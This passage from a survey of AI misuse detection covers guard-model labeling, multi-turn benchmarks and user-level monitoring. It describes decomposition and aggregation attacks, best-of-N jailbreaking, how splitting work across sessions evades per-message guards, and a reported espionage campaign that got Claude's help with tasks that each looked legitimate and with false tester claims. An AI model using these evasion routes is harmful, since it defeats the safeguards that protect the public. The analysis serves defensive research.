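Prompts took their dialogue's label in both versions, so only the response labels changed, and only the response scores fell sharply. A more general cause, such as an unlucky training run, would probably have lowered the prompt scores too.

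The size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table, because the ablation was nested. To see what each part of the system contributed, Ghosh and colleagues removed one part after another without putting any back. Before they removed the separate response labels, they had already taken out 5,200 artificially generated refusals and nine detailed categories of harm. The table therefore shows what the response labels contributed to a reduced system. Their contribution to the complete guard, which scored 0.757 on WildGuardTest responses and 0.883 on XSTest, could be larger or smaller.

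The choice of jury is another complication, because Ghosh and colleagues picked the three models and their instructions for agreement with WildGuard, an existing guard whose license kept them from using it directly. They also describe both response test sets as similar to WildGuard's training data. The new guard may therefore have learned some of WildGuard's tendencies from the jury's labels, and these would raise its scores on those tests. This is unlikely to account for most of a drop of 24 to 27 points, since the inherited labels were wrong about refusals in an obvious way. A count of the refusals that each version wrongly flagged would be better evidence than F1.

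### Cutting at the first bad reply

Each AEGIS2.0 dialogue had at most one response to relabel. In a longer conversation, someone has to find the harmful turn first. *CompanionSafe* uses the list of offending replies from its judge model, Claude Sonnet 5. If $t^*$ is the first reply on that list, and $D_{\le t}$ is the dialogue up to and including the companion's reply number $t$, each unsafe dialogue yields two training examples:

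$$x_{\text{safe}} = D_{\le t^*-1}, \qquad x_{\text{unsafe}} = D_{\le t^*}.$$

If the companion first misbehaves in its fourth reply, the safe example stops after the third reply and the unsafe example stops after the fourth. The rest of the dialogue is not used. If the companion misbehaves in its first reply, there is no safe example, which is presumably why the dataset has 10,561 unsafe examples and only 7,142 safe ones.

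The two examples share their characters, topic and early history, so a guard cannot use these to tell them apart. However, they differ in the user's last message as well as the companion's reply, so a guard could learn to flag the user's final push for the forbidden behavior, whatever the companion answered. Adding an example with a safe reply to the same message would prevent this, but the cutting method never produces one.

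The resulting guard classified 73.5% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 46.7% for Llama Guard 3, the model it started from, when given the same safety policy. Its F1 of 77.5 is only slightly above the 76.2 that a guard would score by flagging everything, because 62% of the test examples are unsafe.

The method assumes that a dialogue has a single onset, before which everything is safe. This is doubtful even for *CompanionSafe*'s own data, because the judge checked each dialogue for only one target behavior. A companion tested for infidelity might manipulate the user two replies earlier, and the cut would label that manipulation safe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also tested as a guard in the final comparison, with a policy covering all 13 categories of harm. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about 146 of the 329 safe examples, even though the labels came from its own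 earlier judgments. Some of those flags were surely excessive, but others probably identified harms that the first pass did not check for.

### Replaying the conversation without a turn

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, used a more direct test to label the turns in their dataset, MTAG-Bench. They replaced one user message with neutral text, kept the others, and had the assistant answer again. A judge model then scored the new conversation. If the unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, the replaced message counted as strong evidence, and if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40, the message counted as weak evidence. A change of less than 0.15 in either direction meant the message had made little difference.

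This method works even when there is no single onset. A role-play setup in the second message and a request in the sixth can both count, if removing either one makes the outcome much safer. But at least one message must have that effect when removed on its own. If a user makes the same harmful request twice, removing either copy leaves the other, so the method may count neither.

Only 117 of the 182 unsafe test conversations got an evidence turn. The other 65 kept their conversation label but got no positive turn labels, which seems better than guessing. Missing evidence was also a sign that the conversation label might be wrong. Two human annotators both confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84% of the conversations where replacing a specific passage had a strong effect, but in only 42% of those where no passage had a clear effect.

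MTAG-Bench labels only user messages, while *CompanionSafe* covers the companion's bad replies, so the two datasets differ in whose responsibility they record. If an assistant's careless suggestion gives a user a harmful idea, MTAG-Bench has no way to mark the suggestion as evidence.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* also shows that a model can detect unsafe conversations well without locating the harm. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model to do both. When they removed the component that relates turns to one another, average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) for detecting unsafe conversations rose slightly, from 94.5 to 97.5, but turn-level F1 for locating the harm fell from 61.9 to 50.6. Deleting the 15% of the user's words that each model ranked as most incriminating changed 48% of the full model's unsafe verdicts to safe, but only 17% of the reduced model's.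 A third version, trained only to detect unsafe conversations, had a turn-level F1 of 6.8, but this is weak evidence because the part of the model that selects turns had received no training.

Simply asking a language model to find the evidence worked poorly. In conversations with no annotated evidence, a safety judge still identified some messages as evidence 95% of the time, compared with 29% for the trained model. *CompanionSafe* relies on this kind of judge, though finding a companion's bad reply is easier than finding the user messages that led to it.

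### Moving a guard to a new unit

Guards trained on one unit often do badly on another. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to fix this by training a guard on the same cases in several forms. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets of prompts and responses, and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, to classify every version. An extra term in the training objective rewarded it for representing versions of the same case similarly. This term applied only to versions with the same label, so it excluded pairs such as a harmful prompt and its refusal.

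F1 rose by 45 points on average across three unfamiliar benchmarks, and by 57 on the one made of agent logs. Performance on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. A thousand cases were evidently enough to teach the guard to read new formats. The results are weaker evidence about harm that belongs to a conversation as a whole, because every case began as a prompt or a single exchange. The benchmarks tested unfamiliar agent logs and safety policies, not the step from messages to conversations.

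Small changes in format can also greatly affect how many attacks a guard detects. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained guards on only the user's messages from 779 labeled conversations, which cut the length of the input by about 94%. Qwen3Guard detected 93.8% of the attacks in a test set when the messages were in a bulleted list, 33.6% when they were in a numbered list, and 54.9% when it had trained on full conversations. Llama Guard's recall dropped from 75.1% to 24.1% with bullets.

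The words and labels were the same in both lists, so Qwen3Guard's recall depended heavily on the punctuation. Recall also doesn't measure how many harmless conversations a guard would flag. Without the assistant's messages, a conversation in which the assistant refused every request looks the same as one in which it complied, so the label can describe only what the user tried to do.

### When length gives the label away

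A detector can also score well on conversations for reasons unrelated to harm. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, studied "conversational risk accumulation", their term for conversations that become unsafe even though every turn looks acceptable. They first tried a public set of 1,800 conversations based on *CoSafe*. Every positive example had three user turns and every negative example had one, so counting the turns gave a perfect AUC of 1.

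The first scoring formula, which combined signals such as changes of topic and the disclosure of sensitive details, had an AUC of 0.9999 on the original set. Its AUC fell to 0.083 when the same positive examples were compared with harmless conversations that also had three user turns. It ranked most of the harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks, because people's ordinary conversations changed topic more. GPT-4o mini, which read the full text, scored only 0.66 on the original set, where many of the "negative" examples were blunt, one-message attacks that a sensible judge would have considered harmful.

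Mishra and colleagues responded by building a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and every harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. They used it to train CRA-Net, a small network that updates its risk score after each turn. In training, they gave every turn the label of its conversation but weighted turn $t$ of $n$ by $t/n$. A harmless first turn in an unsafe conversation was still labeled unsafe, but it had an eighth of the weight of the last turn. This is cruder than Anthropic's method of weighting tokens by their scores, because it assumes that the evidence always comes late.

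CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.993 on this benchmark, but matching the conversations' lengths had not removed every shortcut. When the researchers paraphrased the templates behind the conversations, the AUC dropped to 0.829. They also trained CRA-Net on two kinds of attack and tested it on a third, in which a user gathers details about a person. The AUC was 0, meaning that every harmful conversation scored below every harmless one. CRA-Net had apparently treated names as a sign of danger, and the harmless twins, which discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, mentioned more names and places than the harmful conversations about invented people.

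Mishra and colleagues also tested transfer to what they call human-authored conversations, with three user turns each. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.695, down from 0.996 on the paraphrased benchmark. CRA-Net reached 0.919. The smallest Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard model with no training on the benchmark, did best at 0.997. The researchers recommend CRA-Net mainly for its speed and its turn-by-turn scores.

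The 750 harmful conversations came from *CoSafe*. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand existing prompts into dialogues, and edited them by hand only when GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered, so "human-authored" is not an accurate description. The 222 harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. The two sets therefore differ in origin and style as well as safety, and a detector could use those differences to tell them apart. The harmful question also came last every time, which favors a detector trained to give later turns more weight.

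Another reported figure cannot be right. Mishra and colleagues say that Qwen3Guard would have to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of the harmful ones. If that were true, the model's AUC could be at most 0.95.

CRA-Net's AUC of 0.919 means that it usually scored harmful conversations higher than harmless ones, but it still missed most of the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues had chosen its threshold on the artificial benchmark, where it caught 90% of harmful conversations. At the same threshold on the new conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones.

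## Harm divided among harmless-looking requests

Someone who wants help with a harmful project can make several requests that each look acceptable, in one conversation or many, and combine the results later. Each request may be correctly labeled "safe".

### Pieces of information and pieces of work

In an aggregation attack, the pieces are facts, such as the working hours, route and coffee stop that the stalker in the earlier example combined.

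In split-task misuse, each request asks the model to do part of the work of a harmful task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe people who sought remote jobs under false identities and had language models draft their cover letters and answer interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for. Researchers also call split-task misuse a decomposition attack, and many use that name for aggregation as well.

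Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition. If a user pursues a harmful goal $h$ through requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$, then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \nvDash h \text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish", so the requests together accomplish the goal but no single request does. The definition also fits aggregation attacks if the pieces are the facts in the answers and $h$ is the knowledge the user wants to misuse.

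These conditions don't require each request to be innocent. Stealing a password may be only one step toward emptying a bank account, but a message label can still catch it. Pramod and colleagues describe the harder case with probabilities. If $m_t$ is the latest message and $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything before it, then

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \quad\text{but}\quad P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t) \to 1.$$

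The message alone gives almost no sign of the goal, while the message and its prefix together nearly prove it.

In an aggregation attack, a user can get some of the facts from a library or a search engine, so a company may have records of only some of the pieces. When a user instead divides up work, the requests more often depend on one another, because a later request may use what an earlier one produced.

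Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLM Censorship* that a user could build a forbidden output from permitted ones by querying a model in separate contexts. They argued that no filter could rule this out without severely limiting the model's usefulness. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extended the idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* to several models, such as a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not.

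### Documented cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software split the attacks into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

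Claude cooperated partly because the operators divided the work into harmless-looking requests, and partly because they claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. Its context was therefore both incomplete and false. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but a label on a single task could not have recorded that the activity was sustained.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds several cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. In an aggregation case, a Chinese defense-intelligence writer spent dozens of sessions asking about publicly reported directed-energy weapons and their suppliers, then had Claude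 draft briefings for restricted circulation.

A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described a way around European trade controls. Real projects evidently don't fit the formal definition neatly, and a single careless request may expose a project.

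Two other cases fit the definition loosely. A studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play because it didn't show how the apps were advertised. Anthropic also attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. The harm in that case comes from the number of answers collected, since one alone does no noticeable harm.

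People can also divide a project without meaning to hide it, because most people who are planning something ask about one thing at a time. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and fireworks law. Nothing in their account shows that he split up his questions to avoid a refusal.

These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable or new, and published reports can only include cases that someone noticed.

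### One request, many senders

Message labels fail on these requests because the same request comes from people who mean harm and people who don't. A classifier that reads only the request receives the same input from both groups, so it must give them the same score, no matter how good the labelers are or how large the model is.

Suppose $H(x)$ people send request $x$ as part of a harmful project and $B(x)$ people send it for other reasons. The most accurate score, in the sense of the lowest average squared error, is the harmful share:

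$$s(x) = \frac{H(x)}{H(x) + B(x)}.$$

Suppose a service has a million harmless users and 20 people working on the same harmful project, which takes three requests. Each request is ordinary enough that 10,000 of the harmless users send it too. The most accurate risk score for any one of the requests is then 20 in 10,020, or about 0.2%, the share of its senders who are working on the project. Judging by that request alone, the service can either flag all of its senders, including 10,000 harmless users, or flag nobody and miss all 20 people on the project.

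Harmful users are easier to identify if the service can see all three requests together. If harmless users send each request independently, only about one in a million will send all three. But harmless requests also come in groups. For example, a web developer who needs a login page probably needs code for sending email too. The last row of the table assumes that 200 harmless users need all three.

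| What the service flags | Harmful users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flagged users who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the requests | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| All three, sent independently by harmless users | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| All three, which some harmless users need together | 20 | 200 | 9% |

Seeing the whole project therefore helps a great deal even in the last case, though most flagged users are still harmless. It helps less when a legitimate job requires the same combination of requests.

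People with harmful aims may word their requests differently from other users, and a classifier could learn that difference. The difference is an unreliable signal, though, because they can usually ask in ordinary words.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem when two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. Such work can lead to painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through, as it was designed to. Anthropic concludes that because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such areas, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

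Even the sender may not know what a request is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat program, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Labeling each researcher's intent would have produced mostly "safe" labels, even though the program was dangerous.

No choice of message labels can fix this. Suppose labelers mark every piece of the three-request project "unsafe". In data that matched real traffic, each request would have 500 "safe" copies for every "unsafe" one, and a guard would learn to let it through. But safety datasets usually contain a much larger share of harm than real traffic. If half the copies came from harmful projects, the guard would learn to score the request 0.5. If all of them did, it would learn to block the request, and so block 10,000 harmless people to stop 20 harmful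 ones. An assistant trained on those labels would learn over-refusal, which means declining requests it should answer.

Labeling each request in a harmful project "safe" is defensible and avoids over-refusal. But the requests in an innocent project get the same labels, so a model trained on them can't learn to tell the two projects apart.

Labelers could instead mark only the request that completes the project. That works if the model also sees the earlier requests. If it sees only the marked one, it learns to treat whichever request came last as harmful, even though the facts in an aggregation attack can often be requested in any order.

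### How the pieces look alone

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested how harmless such pieces can look. They built 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as falsifying audit records, and had GPT-4o divide each task into an average of about six pieces. Three guard models, shown each piece on its own, classified about 97% of the pieces as harmless.

Human labels for a sample of 150 pieces agreed with the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time. Two labelers who each called a random 97% of the pieces harmless would agree about 94% of the time, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. It suggests that people also found nearly all the pieces harmless, but it is little evidence about the other 3%.

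Even so, a guard that flags 3% of pieces independently will flag at least one piece in about 17% of six-piece tasks. The agents in the study did no better. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks when given them in pieces. These six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the divided ones.

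Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's conversation history after every piece. Under *DailySafe*'s rule, a response is judged by the information available at the time. Most of these answers would count as safe under that rule, so the agents made few mistakes that a message label could correct.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, varied how much of a harmful project a model could see at once. They gave nine models the pieces of two such projects and counted an attempt as successful if the model produced at least half of the required components. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new session. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase.

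Brown and colleagues measured how well a guard can rank single pieces of a divided question. Their test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, used two sets of questions about biology and cybersecurity. One was WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge that leading models nearly always answer. For the other, GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to be more dangerous, and the researchers kept only those that safety-trained versions of Claude refused. A model then divided questions from both sets into smaller ones. The researchers labeled pieces of the refused questions "unsafe" and pieces of the original WMDP questions "safe".

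The table gives the AUC for these pieces and for ordinary jailbreak prompts based on the same two sets.

| Guard | Jailbreak prompts | Pieces of divided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 after fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The fine-tuned guard was trained on a fifth of the prompts of each kind, which gave the defender an advantage, but divided questions were still harder to detect than jailbreaks.

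The scores are low partly because of how the pieces are labeled. Each piece of a dangerous question gets the whole question's label, even if the piece is a textbook question about cells. If Llama Guard ranks that piece as harmless, its score drops, though a human labeler who saw only the piece would probably agree with the ranking. This form of label conversion has the same weakness as copying a dialogue's label onto a refusal.

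Perfect ranking may also be impossible, because questions from both sets could yield the same piece. The fine-tuned guard scored 0.76, so the text of the pieces contains some information about which set they came from. But that information may not be about harm, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the dangerous questions and the guard may have picked up traces of its style.

### Reading the pieces together

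Brown and colleagues next tried to classify users, assuming that a company can tell which requests come from the same person. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scored every prompt, and the system kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30. A model then read these together and decided whether the user was harmful. When Llama-3-70B made this decision, the AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time. The same change raised the fine-tuned Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79.

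Llama Guard was better at judging single prompts, so the larger model's advantage presumably came from relating the prompts to one another. But that model may not have identified their combined purpose. The simulated users had sent between 10 and 400 prompts, while an attack on one question was limited to 12 calls. A harmful user's prompts therefore probably came from many unrelated questions, and a model could do well just by detecting that many of the prompts were slightly suspicious. Precision also fell as the share of harmless traffic rose.

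DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Chen, Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the separate requests linked to the harmful goal they serve. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the part about agents contains 582 harmful sequences of requests and 583 benign ones. Each harmful sequence has a stated goal and three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. People checked how the goals were divided, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

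Chen and colleagues used the dataset to test sequential monitors, which reread all of a user's requests each time a new one arrives. They found that these monitors worked well even on cheap models. Their scoring gave credit for any flag at or before the marked request, even a flag on a harmless opening request. When a monitor should raise a flag is a separate question that matters most for agents.

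Pramod and colleagues turned the sequences into full trajectories by having a model, Gemma 4, write the agent's messages and the tool results. A monitor that judged each of the agent's messages alone reached an AUC of 0.90, and one that judged the same messages with the whole history reached 0.95. At a threshold that flagged no more than 10% of benign trajectories, adding the history raised recall from 78% to 94%. A sequential monitor, which judged the intent of all the tasks together, had an AUC of 0.96.

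An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one message at a time, given how poorly Llama Guard ranked the pieces of divided questions, but the two tests differ. The monitor scored many messages per trajectory, and the highest score decided the result. It also read the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. In many trajectories, the agent did something plainly harmful well before the marked request, such as sending an email designed to steal passwords. Gemma had sometimes seen the overall goal and acted on it early. Many of these sequences therefore meet the formal definition, because no single request accomplishes the goal, but they are not harmless at every step.

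A different approach is to label what a user has accumulated. Isak and Dressman had experts list the components that an attack requires, and a judge model checked which of them each simulated attacker had obtained. The label is the share of components obtained, and attackers with at least half count as successful. Their detector, Magnet, works in a similar way. For each session $j$, a model reads only the assistant's outputs and fills in a list $v_j$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every component that the outputs contain. The user's inventory is

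$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

which has a one wherever any session had a one. The system flags a user whose inventory contains a large enough share of the components of any listed attack.

On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately found only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet found 75% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A simpler detector that judged each user's 20 most suspicious messages together, much as Brown and colleagues did, found 72%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions.

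The test favors Magnet, because both the labels and the detector count components from expert lists. An attack that no expert has listed would go unnoticed. The inventory also never shrinks, so a web developer who uses the service for years may collect a login form, some email code and hosting instructions for unrelated clients, and reach a high count without any harmful project.

The labels have the opposite problem with failed attacks, which Isak and Dressman put among the negative examples along with ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Someone who tries to build a phishing kit is labeled harmless if they obtain three of its eight components and an attacker if they obtain four.

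## Labels on sessions, accounts and users

A label on a user's activity can record how often something happened, in what order and over how long. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that the assistant will answer one. If the assistant refuses 399 versions and answers the 400th, message labels show 400 unsafe prompts and one unsafe reply. One refused prompt may come from a curious person, but 400 versions show that the sender is persistent.

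A session label covers one sitting, so it suits repeated attempts made close together. It lapses when the sitting ends. An account label can last for years and can lead to someone losing access to the service.

A service can find repeated attempts by counting an account's flags. Counting doesn't help with the click farm described earlier, because no single click deserves a flag.

### Summarizing a user's activity

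Sumers and colleagues designed Anthropic's summarizing monitor partly for harms like the click farm. A model summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that record the user's apparent intent and any real-world results. The monitor's report on a user's summaries breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

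A reviewer who agrees that a report looks worrying reads the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations. A model that had mistaken a software tester for a click farmer would probably cite the clicks that seemed to confirm its mistake.

The monitor can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Its instructions describe known harms and tell it to flag other clearly harmful use. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not covered.

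Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. At that rate, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 with significant inaccuracies. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 288, but reviewers could miss an attempt to buy explosives that appeared in only one interaction if the summary of that interaction was inaccurate.

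Reports on users are the labels that can lead to a ban. Sumers and colleagues found these reports highly reliable in practice but published no figures for their precision or recall. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam, so they had little chance to learn from real traffic how well the monitor catches serious harm.

### Harmless messages as evidence

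Under a user label, a harmless message can count against the person who sent it. In the stalking case, the question about cafés seemed ordinary when it was sent on Wednesday, but by Friday it had become evidence. An investigator should treat it as evidence, but with a user label it would make a bad training example.

Suppose a service bans someone who sent 2,000 messages, five of which asked for help with fraud. If developers labeled every message unsafe because of the ban, 1,995 harmless messages would become examples of unsafe text. Multiple-instance learning deals with the same problem in conversations, but a user's history contains many more messages, so the label is weaker evidence about each one.

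A user's aims can also change while the label stays the same. Someone who writes in January about wanting to hurt a former partner may have recovered by June, when they ask about hotels in the partner's city for a work trip. A permanent label would make those questions look sinister, but if the label had expired in February, the system could miss someone who still meant harm and had only waited. A later expiry date makes the first error more likely and the second less likely.

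Account labels are also difficult because an account isn't a person. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen a company's login credentials. Labeling that account as harmful would count against the company, which was the victim of the theft. A company's account may also serve thousands of employees, only one of whom is misusing it. User labels therefore depend on reliably linking requests to one user, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

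### Warning signs that build up

Information about a user can change how the assistant answers the next message instead of leading to a judgment about the account. OpenAI has taken this approach to conversations about suicide and violence.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in August, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards work in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, where content that ChatGPT would normally block might get through, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In October, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported the company's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, harder conversations.

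In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation and to interpret later requests in light of them. ChatGPT might then respond to an ordinary-looking question by withholding harmful details, trying to calm the situation or directing the person to support.

The other change was the safety summary, a short factual note that carries information from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which are separate from ChatGPT's general memory and personalization. OpenAI uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It keeps them for a limited time, which makes sense because people's intentions change, but it hasn't said how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long that context should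 count.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The tests across conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company published the improvements but not the baselines, and it didn't state whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each improvement still sets a ceiling on the rate before the update:

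| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if the gain is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

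On either reading, ChatGPT had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations. That is hard to reconcile with 95% reliability a few months earlier, unless the tests were very different. They probably were, because OpenAI designed the May tests around difficult cases in which the risk became clear only over time. The new rates could still be low, because a relative gain of 50% might mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 10% to 15%.

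OpenAI also graded the safety summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that about a third of the summaries scored 5 and the rest scored 4, which would be reassuring, or that about five-sixths scored 5 and the rest scored 1. A false summary can do more damage than a false sentence in a chat, because it affects later conversations and the user may not know why the assistant has become cautious. The scores cover only summaries that the system wrote, so they don't show how often it failed to write one.

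Users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but it is weak evidence about unusual users, such as a crime novelist whose research has produced a worrying summary. The system covers only self-harm and harm to others so far. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a professional and an attacker can ask the same sequence of questions.

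### Finding 100 people in a million

A mistaken safety note makes one answer too cautious, while a mistaken verdict on an account can shut someone out. As with the detector for signs of psychosis or mania, most flags will be wrong if harmful users are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of users who are harmful, $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

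Suppose 100 users in a million are harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 90 harmful users and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 11,000. Improving recall would hardly help, since perfect recall would add only ten correct flags.

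False flags accumulate over repeated checks, as they do over long conversations. If the service assesses every user once a month and the errors are independent, about 11% of harmless users will receive at least one false flag within a year.

Human review removes many false flags, but when nearly everyone under review is harmless, even a low error rate among reviewers can lead them to ban more harmless users than harmful ones. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 9,999 harmless cases, they would ban about 100 harmless people, more than the 90 harmful users the detector had found.

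At OpenAI, an automated flag leads to the most serious consequences only after several further decisions. Trained reviewers look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and relevant behavior over time. They may dismiss the case, find a violation or send the case for more detailed review. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a further investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.

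The police criteria are deliberately flexible because someone planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Requiring all three would miss such people, but reviewers who accept less will sometimes misjudge what a user intends. Even a complete record of a person's messages may not be enough to predict what the person will do.

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The label then applies to the person, as far as OpenAI can identify them, and a mistaken label can affect every account OpenAI links to them. Users can appeal. Anthropic granted about a tenth as many appeals as it received in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show how often bans are wrong, because many people never appeal.

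### How long the record lasts

A service can judge a user's activity only if it still has a record of it. Many businesses have arranged zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or responses after processing them. An automated system can still check each request as it arrives, along with any earlier conversation the customer sends with it, but it can't compare separate conversations from different days.

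Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the text, to enforce its usage policy, so it could notice an account with hundreds of flags. But without the text, nobody can check whether those flags were right or search the unflagged requests for a pattern.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its Mythos-class models, the most capable ones it sells, which include Claude Fable 5. It began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Consumer accounts didn't change, because the company already kept their conversations. Anthropic argued that its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which the company predicted that customers would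 dislike the rule but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests."

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in some circumstances, and a log that they can't alter records each access. The conditions have loosened slightly. The original text, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, allowed access when a conversation had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. The current text gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when reviewers may look. The original also allowed Anthropic to keep data beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal requirement, but an automated flag is now enough. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* puts the limit for flagged content at two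 years. A label on one message can therefore affect how much of a user's history is available for later judgments.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Automated systems read the text, which is kept either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action.

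OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. Convective says that the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling policy selects it, and that the record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copies of them.

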